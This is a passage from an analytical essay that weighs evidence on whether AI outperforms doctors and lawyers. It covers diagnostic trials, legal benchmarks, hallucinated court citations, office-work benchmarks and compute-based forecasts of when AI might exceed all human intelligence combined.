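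Task length may also be the wrong thing to extrapolate for doctors. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. By that definition, much of a family doctor's month consists of several hundred short tasks, and the leading models passed a 15-minute horizon long ago. A two-year lawsuit is much closer to what METR means by a long task. If AI made few enough serious mistakes, it could therefore surpass doctors at consultations without any further growth in its horizon and still be unable to conduct a lawsuit from start to finish.

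## How AI compares with doctors

The study that prompted Musk's 2024 post, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a chatbot makes doctors better at diagnosis. It measured the chatbot on its own only as a secondary analysis. The researchers recruited 50 American physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 still in training, with a median of three years in practice. They gave a random half of them GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT's paid version. Both groups could also use their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

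For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group an answer came from. A score of 92% therefore means 92% of the available points for written reasoning, not a correct diagnosis in 92% of cases.

| Who answered | Median score | Difference from doctors without GPT-4 (95% confidence interval) |
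|---|---|---|
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 74% | |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 16 points (2 to 30) |

The newspapers' figure of 90% for the chatbot alone is slightly wrong. They may have added the 16-point difference to the other doctors' 74%. The press also called all three figures averages, but they are medians.

The result for GPT-4 alone is based on 18 answers, three for each of the six cases, to a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The interval runs from a gap too small for most patients to notice to a very large one. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the comparison between the two groups of doctors rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one.

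The trial used cases that were already written up, so it didn't test history-taking or examination. It also involved no treatment, so it couldn't show whether patients would have done better. Goh and colleagues warned against using their results to justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, used a similar design to test decisions about what to do next, with 92 physicians and five cases. This time GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

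### Newer models on written cases

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the cases from both trials to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. Its median score on the five management cases was 89%. GPT-4 alone had scored 42%, doctors with GPT-4 41%, and doctors without it 34%. The estimated gap between o1-preview and doctors without AI was 48 percentage points, with an interval from 38 to 59. This is the clearest example of a large margin in any of the studies here, though it is based on only five cases.

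On the six diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97%, 20 points higher than doctors without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.4 to 41 points). The researchers collected only one answer per case. Six cases are too few to measure the difference precisely, which is also a problem for the original trial.

The same paper also tested o1-preview on a larger set of cases, 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal's puzzles have been used to test medical software since the 1950s. The model listed the correct diagnosis among its suggestions in 78% of the cases and put it first in 52%. It may have read some of them in training, but it did about as well on those published after its training data ended (74%, against 80% on the earlier ones, a difference that could easily be chance).

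Brodeur and colleagues also used 20 simulated patients from a teaching programme. Graders gave o1-preview full marks for its written reasoning 78 out of 80 times, compared with 28 out of 80 for fully trained doctors. But the model was not significantly better than doctors, or even doctors in training, at listing the conditions that would be dangerous to miss. This second measure matters more for a patient, because well-written reasoning is of little use if it misses a condition such as a heart attack.

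The models' scores also depend on which part of the reasoning researchers test. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. Every model was weakest at differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and stronger at final diagnosis and management. Doctors most need that list at the start of a case, when they have little information.

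### Choosing what to ask

A complete written case removes a large part of a diagnostician's work, which is deciding what to find out. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tried to put it back. The team, from Microsoft, turned 304 of the *New England Journal* puzzles into a kind of interview:

1. The doctor or AI system sees two or three sentences about the patient.
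2. It asks questions or orders specific tests. A separate language model, which holds the full case, reveals only what was asked for, and makes up plausible results for tests that the original case doesn't mention.
3. Each test adds to an estimated bill.
4. The doctor or system commits to one diagnosis, and another model grades it against the published answer.

Microsoft's system for this, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the work. Running on OpenAI's o3, it solved 80% of the cases at about $2,400 each, and 85.5% at about $7,200 each in its most thorough setting. The 21 general physicians who took part, with a median of 12 years' experience, solved 20% of the cases they attempted, at about $3,000 each.

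The doctors had to work without search engines, colleagues, textbooks or AI, because the answers are online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that such conditions strip away much of real practice. When general physicians could use reference materials, in the version published in *Science* in October 2026, the system's lead shrank from four times the doctors' accuracy to a little over twice, the comparison that opens Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The physicians solved 36.1% of the cases and the system solved 83.2%, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). On a set of emergency cases, the figures were 46.8% and 80.3%.

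Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying models. GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the complex cases by itself, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Adding the panel of simulated doctors raised that by only about four points, though it saved roughly $3,000 a case. In practice, specialists or whole teams would handle such patients, but Microsoft tested neither. Nori and colleagues argue that no single doctor could be expected to master every field the cases covered, and ask whether the fair comparison is with a hospital team. The figures therefore overstate what a patient loses by not having the AI if her general practitioner can refer her to a good hospital.

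The puzzles also include no healthy patients, so they can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. Suppose one in 1,000 people who see a doctor about a headache has a brain tumour, and a system detects every tumour but wrongly suspects one in 3% of the other patients. It would produce about 30 false alarms for each real tumour, each leading to a scan and weeks of fear. General practitioners spend much of their day deciding that nothing serious is wrong, which the benchmark doesn't test.

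### Real patients

Brodeur and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary practice, using the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians the same text at three stages of each patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
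|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

*Share of patients with the exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, among the suggestions.*

When patients arrived, the model diagnosed nine more of them correctly than the better physician did. By the time they were admitted, its lead had shrunk to two. The model worked from the usual messy hospital records, so the complaint that AI succeeds only on tidy cases doesn't apply here. But KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted the model would have done as well with the file of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

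The two physicians read about the patients but couldn't see them. A doctor at the bedside notices when a patient is grey, confused or in more pain than he admits, but a text-only comparison includes these signs only if someone else writes them down. Besides diagnosing patients, emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who can't wait, who can go home and what to do in the next ten minutes.

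In their 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues claimed superhuman results in every experiment. They toned this down in the journal version by dropping "superhuman", but still claimed in the abstract that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments. That claim is too strong, given the results on dangerous diagnoses.

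In *Towards conversational diagnostic AI*, Tu and colleagues had actors play patients in text chats. AMIE, a Google system that talks to patients, diagnosed them more accurately than primary care doctors did, but few doctors normally work by text chat, so the format favoured AMIE. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took the histories of real patients who had come to a primary care practice with urgent concerns, and suggested possible diagnoses to them. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the practice's doctors, even though AMIE was at a disadvantage because it had only the chat to go on and no access to medical records. The Google team designed the study to test whether AMIE was safe and practical enough for further research, and they call for larger comparative trials.

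AMIE leads the conversation, but models can do much worse when members of the public have to lead it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not directly translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in about a third of cases or fewer, no better than a control group without them. The cases were fictional and the models are now old, but newer models would also have to get the relevant facts from someone who doesn't know which facts are relevant.

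The largest study in working clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), tested whether AI improves clinicians' performance. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, conducted it with OpenAI, which supplied the model. Penda already had software with fixed decision rules, which worked well for the few conditions it covered. The new tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups did not report significantly different outcomes. Either most of the avoided errors would not have affected patients' outcomes, or they would have affected too few patients for the study to detect a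 difference. OpenAI's involvement is a reason for an independent group to repeat the study.

Penda's clinicians remained responsible for every visit, so the study doesn't show how AI Consult would have done alone. It is good evidence that AI can improve care in a place with few specialists, which may be more useful to know for a clinic deciding what to buy.

### Radiologists after 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

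He was largely right that software would become good at reading images. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted the images by risk, and one radiologist read each image except the riskiest, which two read. The radiologists in this group had 44% fewer readings to do and found more cancers. In 2026 the researchers reported that the women in the AI group had no more cancers appear between screenings than the others. The trial measured illness in patients, unlike tests based on written cases.

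The profession grew all the same. Lohr (2025), in the Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Mousa (2025), in *The algorithm will see you now*, reports record numbers of American training places and record vacancy rates. Her reasons are that software that did well in tests often did worse in other hospitals, that regulators and insurers were wary of letting it work alone, and that radiologists do much more than read images. They also talk to other doctors, advise on which scan to order, perform procedures and teach. In one study she cites, reading images took up only 36% of their time.

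That figure allows a rough calculation. If software took over all the reading and nothing else, each radiologist could handle

$$\frac{1}{1-0.36} \approx 1.56$$

times as many patients. The number of radiologists needed would then fall only if demand for scans rose by less than 56%. Faster and cheaper scans tend to increase demand, so even complete success at the task Hinton had in mind need not have emptied the profession.

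Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The correction is fair, but it amounts to admitting that his advice was wrong, since a hospital that had followed it would now be short of radiologists. His forecast about a single task was also not enough for people who had just decided on a career, because they needed to know about the whole occupation.

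I would be wary, though, of reading radiology as proof that doctors are safe.

The image-reading programs of the past decade mostly looked for a few findings on one kind of scan and left the rest of the job to people. A general language model can also read the patient's history, draft the report, suggest the next scan and answer the referring doctor's questions. These are some of the tasks that protected radiologists from the earlier software. Slow approval, liability questions and rising demand would still apply, but machines can now attempt more of the job.

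### How large the margin is

On difficult written cases, the evidence supports Musk's claim that AI beats doctors by a "large margin" when those doctors are generalists. At least under Microsoft's original rules, it also supports a stronger claim than his later one that AI is better than "most" doctors, because even GPT-4o, a general chatbot model then a year old, outscored all 21 physicians in the 2025 study. It solved 49% of the cases, and the best physician solved 41%. Nobody has shown the same against specialists working in their own fields.

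In second opinions based on real emergency records, the AI's lead over the better physician was useful at arrival, at about 12 percentage points, but negligible at admission, at about three. AMIE roughly matched doctors in conversation with real patients. The models in several of these studies are one or two generations old, so current systems may well do better on the text-based tasks. None of the studies compared AI with doctors at examining patients, carrying out treatment or looking after someone for months, so how even newer models would compare on those tasks remains untested.

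Musk's predictions go furthest where there is the least evidence. In July 2026 he wrote that "your future doctor will be AI", though probably not one whose name people know today, according to Basenor's *Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune reports that he had gone further in January, when he said on the podcast *Moonshots* that by 2030 there would probably be more of Tesla's Optimus robots "that are great surgeons than there are all surgeons on Earth".

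Surgery depends on touch, dexterity and the ability to react when a vessel tears, and a diagnosis score measures none of these. Brodeur and colleagues state that their results do not represent surgical decisions, let alone operations. To meet Musk's date, Tesla would have to build a robot that can perform surgery, show that it is safe on patients and make it in very large numbers within about four years. Tesla has already missed ambitious production targets for its Optimus robot.

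## How AI compares with lawyers and other office professionals

Law is a cleaner test of Musk's 2024 claim than medicine because nearly everything a lawyer produces is written or spoken, so physical skills matter much less. However, researchers have mostly measured the parts of legal work that are easy to grade. An expert can mark the answer to a research question in minutes, but may never find out whether a client was right to settle.

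### The bar exam

American law graduates generally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had placed "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated one. A separate paper reported that GPT-4 scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most states use. That is enough to pass in every jurisdiction, according to Tech Brew (2024).

GPT-4's reported percentile on the bar exam was less solid than its passing result. Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4's bar exam performance*, showed that GPT-4 came near the 90th percentile when compared with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July, and they score well below the usual candidates. Among all test-takers, GPT-4 would have placed around the 68th percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, though the original researchers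 reject that estimate. When Martínez compared GPT-4 with only those candidates who passed, the group closest to working lawyers, it fell to about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so its exact rank on the bar exam no longer matters much. But its rank fell from the top tenth to the middle only because Martínez compared the same answers with a different group of people. GPT-4 was also weakest on the essays, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's daily work.

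### Research and drafting

Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, has twice compared legal software with lawyers on the kind of work law firms sell. For the *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, large law firms supplied sample questions, documents, model answers and marking criteria. Independent lawyers, chosen to represent the average lawyer, received the work as if it came from an ordinary client. They had two weeks to complete it and didn't know they were in a study. A language model then marked every answer against the firms' criteria.

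| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Research in company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

The lead on data extraction is within the margin of error, but the first three leads are large. The lawyers were clearly better at redlining and at research in company filings, which takes several steps that build on one another.

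The table probably overstates how well the software performs relative to lawyers. It compares the best of up to four tools with a single group of lawyers, and companies could withdraw a product from any task before publication. LexisNexis, one of the largest legal publishers, withdrew from every task in the report. The start-up Harvey, whose tool had the top score on several tasks, withdrew from the task of researching company filings.

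The tools were also asked to extract every passage in a contract that disclaimed a warranty. Each tool found at least one of the three passages, but none found them all. This mistake would worry a client because a partial answer looks complete to someone who hasn't read the contract.

The second study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research, came out in October 2025 and used more rigorous grading. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers to 200 questions about American law without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity for 10%. Three specialised legal products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall. Lawyers from an American firm, who could use any resource except generative AI, scored 69%. ChatGPT and the specialised products were all about 80% accurate, but ChatGPT cited weaker sources.

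This lead is real but modest, and part of it may come from the length of the answers. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which were more likely to leave out something on the markers' list, but they received fewer scores of zero. They also did better on four of the ten types of question, typically where the answer depended on context or on weighing several sources.

Vals AI gives another comparison that makes the lead look much bigger. The AI products, on average, beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions. Where AI was ahead, the average margin was 31 percentage points, and where the lawyers were ahead, it was nine. Taken together, these figures imply an overall gap of

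$$0.75 \times 31 - 0.25 \times 9 = 21$$

points, yet the published scores differ by only five to nine. The margins must rest on some other basis of calculation, so the overall scores are the safer guide.

Neither the lawyers nor the software could ask follow-up questions, although finding out what the client needs to know is a large part of legal research. The study also provides little evidence about the market leaders because key companies did not take part, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

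Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomised trial of whether AI makes people better at legal work, published as *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They gave GPT-4 to some law students and not to others. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly, and not on every task.

Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. They gave 127 students at two American law schools six tasks each, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The tools substantially improved the quality of work on four of the six tasks and saved time on nearly all of them, according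 to LawSites (2025).

A further trial with about 100 students followed in April 2026. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that overall performance rose by nearly 60% with AI, and that students who had used it early on understood the legal principles no worse afterwards. The gains have grown with each generation of models. But students have more to gain than experienced lawyers do. All three trials also measured people working with AI, so they don't show how well AI would do alone.

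### Judging

Graders can check an answer to a legal research question against the law. But judges often have to decide cases in which good lawyers disagree about what the law requires, and in those cases it is unclear what it would mean for AI to do better than a judge.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had already run on 31 American federal judges. The judges had to decide an imaginary appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment had four versions, because the researchers varied two things independently:

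- whether the description of the defendant was sympathetic;
- whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, the earlier rulings that courts are supposed to follow.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but failed.

Someone who thinks judges should apply the rules and ignore their feelings could see this result as favoring GPT-4o. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes a passage in which Posner and Saran see some merit in the judges' approach, because departing from the rules can sometimes be a strength. The same experiment on law students gave results like GPT-4o's, so strict rule-following may be a sign of inexperience as much as of being a computer. The experiment used only one invented case and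 one model, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

Posner thinks AI is unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Some scholars and judges have proposed a smaller role for language models, such as working out what a disputed word in a contract means. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even in this smaller role.

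### Invented cases

In 2023 two New York lawyers representing a client in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. ChatGPT had generated the decisions and the quotations from them. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers asked ChatGPT for the text and submitted what it produced. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

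Language models can easily invent citations by mistake. The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that citations all follow the same format, so a model can produce a convincing one for a case that doesn't exist. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to look it up.

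Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many of the people responsible were not lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

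The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. The law professor Eugene Volokh suspects that thousands of invented citations have escaped notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026). Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. His counts fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which he attributes largely to better models, though the latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions.

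A tool can have an excellent average score and still invent cases. Suppose it answers 98 of 100 research questions perfectly but invents the key case in the other two, scoring zero on those. Its average is 98%, far above the lawyers' 69% in the Vals study, but a firm that asked it 500 such questions a year could expect ten invented cases.

A long brief multiplies the risk. If each citation has a chance *q* of being invented, independently of the others, then the chance that a brief with *n* citations contains at least one fake is

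$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a legal brief has 30 citations and an AI tool has a 1% chance of inventing each one, independently of the others, the brief has about a 26% chance of containing at least one fake. To lower that chance to 1%, the tool would have to invent no more than about one citation in 3,000. Fakes tend to cluster, so fewer briefs would contain any, but those that did would contain several.

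Lawyers make plenty of mistakes too, such as misquoting cases or stretching their meaning, and those in the Vals study got many answers wrong. But Volokh says that citing a case that doesn't exist was almost unheard of until a few years ago, so courts had no routine for catching it. A fake citation can do more harm than a wrong answer in a study because a judge may base a ruling on it.

The Los Angeles Times article arose from a custody dispute in California over a Labrador called Kyra. One side cited two invented cases, and the other side didn't notice and repeated them in a draft order, which the judge signed. In Mississippi, a federal judge issued an order that a law clerk had used AI to draft. It contained an invented citation and attributed statements to people who don't exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court took the case away from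 the judge in October 2026.

A lawyer's mistakes with AI can also harm the client. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief were made up, and the lawyer kept filing more fake citations after a warning. The judge entered judgment against his client in February 2026 and later ordered the lawyer to pay almost $39,000, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The lawyer had AI check the brief three times but never checked the citations himself. This is the danger, described earlier, of relying on a checker that shares the blind spots of whoever made the mistake.

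Specialised legal software reduces the problem of false information but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that look up their sources still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, and UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an informal analysis of 20 models which found that the newest ones almost never invent academic sources.

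Even so, people don't always use the newest models or check the output. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. The best model's test results can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of work that reaches a court or a journal.

AI's invented cases are still weak evidence that it will never surpass lawyers, because software can check whether a case exists. Charlotin has built a program that does so. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder. According to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years in November 2026. She had used AI to draft submissions that cited invented cases and also real ones that contradicted her.

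Better software also wouldn't change who is responsible for the work. A court can fine or suspend a lawyer, which gives her a reason to read the cases before she signs, but it can't punish a language model. As long as courts require someone they can punish, a firm will need a human lawyer even if the software drafts better than she does. In the terms of the AI Impacts survey, this requirement limits adoption but has no bearing on feasibility.

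### Single tasks and whole projects

Outside law, two benchmarks published in October 2025 cover a wide range of office work, and their first results differed greatly.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and each task ends in a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a person's version with an AI model's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

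In the first results, the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2. The score counts ties in the model's favour, so a model that won 30% of the comparisons, tied 20% and lost 50% would score 50%, even though the graders preferred the human's work more often. The score also counts every loss equally, whether the model's report had a clumsy paragraph or would have bankrupted the client.

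*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tested AI agents on complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

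Much of the difference comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval consists mostly of documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle best, while many of the freelance projects require drawings, sound or three-dimensional models. The freelance projects are also larger, and a client can't use incomplete work, such as a building plan without the upper floor.

Size alone can have a dramatic effect, for the same reason as in the job of 20 steps described earlier. If a project has five parts and an agent matches a professional on each of them 47.6% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of delivering the whole project is

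$$0.476^5 \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4%. That this almost equals the Remote Labor Index result is a coincidence, since the two benchmarks contain different work. It does show that a system can match professionals on nearly half of all tasks and still fail at almost every project.

The same arithmetic also means the second number can catch up quickly. If the agent completed each part 90% of the time, it would complete 59% of such projects. A very low score on whole projects is therefore weak evidence that AI is decades away from doing them. These first results are also more than a year old.

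Both benchmarks start after someone has decided what to make and written the instructions, and in an office those steps may be harder than carrying out the task.

### What reaches the customer

Programming is the office work that AI has changed most, so it is a good place to look for effects beyond test scores. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase to match.

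Writing code is one step in making a product. Somebody also has to choose what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it, and writing code faster helps with none of these. As in radiology, speeding up one task had a much smaller effect on the whole job. Still, a 30% increase in releases would be large for almost any other office tool.

Scientific research requires more judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

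Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers knew the questions so well that they may have been unusually hard to please. Still, the agents did the part that is easiest to test and fell short at deciding which experiments would be convincing. METR's staff saw something similar when they asked models to design new tests of AI.

### How far the lead extends

AI already outperforms lawyers by Musk's "large margin" on some tasks. By early 2025, the best tools were more than 20 points ahead of average lawyers at answering questions about documents, summarising them and analysing transcripts. Their lead in legal research later that year was under ten points. Lawyers were about 15 points ahead at redlining. Newer models probably score higher on all these tasks, and may have overtaken lawyers at redlining.

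Both Vals studies compared AI with ordinary lawyers, so neither shows how it would do against a 90th-percentile lawyer, the standard in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. None of the legal studies tested AI on negotiating a settlement, questioning a witness or getting a client to disclose an embarrassing fact before the other side finds it. Nor did any have AI or lawyers run a case from the first meeting to the judgment. A fair test of that would take years, and the model would be obsolete by the time it ended.

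## Exceeding all humans combined

Musk also predicts that machine intelligence will exceed the intelligence of all people combined. This is a much stronger claim than that AI will surpass doctors and lawyers, which compares AI with individuals. An AI system could beat every individual at every digital task and still fall short of humanity as a whole, because billions of people working in parallel achieve far more than any one of them could.

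In May 2024, in the talk in which he called biological intelligence a backstop, Musk said that more than 99% of all intelligence would "eventually" be digital, according to Axios' *Musk*. Asia Business Daily's *Musk* reports that he expected the biological share to fall below 1%. Musk gave no date. He was predicting a huge change from what he had seen himself, since he also said that AI had so far been "terrible" at his questions about rocket engines and electrochemistry, and that SpaceX used basically none of it.

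The human share could fall this far without anyone becoming less intelligent. Human muscles supply a tiny fraction of the power that moves goods today, mostly because engines have added so much more.

### Always about five years away

Musk has dated the "all humans" prediction at least three times. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, paraphrased him as saying in April 2024 that he expected AI to be smarter than every human on Earth within five years. The paraphrase could mean each human or all of them together. The second meaning is more likely, because in the same interview Musk expected AI to pass "any one human" by the end of 2025, and he is unlikely to have given the same event a date three years later.

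At Davos on 22 January 2026, Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively "probably by 2030 or 2031, call it 5 years from now", according to NDTV. The summary by the World Economic Forum (2026), which hosted the talk, gives only "By 2030", which makes the forecast sound firmer and slightly earlier than it was. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI might exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in around five years, and called this a guess, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI*.

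If the 2024 remark was about humanity as a whole, his expected date has moved from about April 2029 to about July 2031. The delay of some 27 months matches the time between the two interviews, so he now expects the event to be as far away as he did in the first one. Most of the delay came before Davos, since July 2031 still falls within the range he gave there.

### Counting brains in chips

Musk tends to describe intelligence as a measurable output of power stations and chips. On the podcast *Moonshots* in January 2026, he said that the future currency would "essentially just be wattage", and that what mattered was how much power people turned into work, either "intelligence or matter manipulation" (transcript in The Singju Post (2026)). If intelligence is proportional to computing power, one can estimate when machines will have more of it than people. This calculation gives a date close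 to Musk's, though he may not have used it.

A forecast that AI will exceed all humans combined first needs an estimate of one brain's computing power. Carlsmith (2020) produced one for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods of estimation, and concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. One of the methods, which adds up the signalling between neurons, gave a range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. These estimates cover only the hardware that would be enough if someone knew how to write the right software.

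Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so on the middle estimate one chip has as much computing power as one brain. Matching 8.2 billion people would take 8.2 billion chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

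If the stock doubles every *T* months, the time until parity is

$$t = T\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{N\,b}{c\,S}\right),$$

where *N* is the number of people, *b* the operations per second of a brain, *c* those of a chip, and *S* the present stock of chips. With the middle estimate, the fraction is 8.2 billion divided by 20 million, or 410, which takes about 8.7 doublings.

According to a page that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026, the world's total AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, doubling every seven months. More recently, Epoch AI found that the capacity sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will soon grow at the same rate, because recent chips make up most of it.

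| Operations per second in a brain | H100s needed | Doublings from end of 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 82 million | 2.0 | March 2027 | July 2027 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 8.2 billion | 8.7 | January 2031 | July 2032 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 820 billion | 15.3 | December 2034 | June 2037 |

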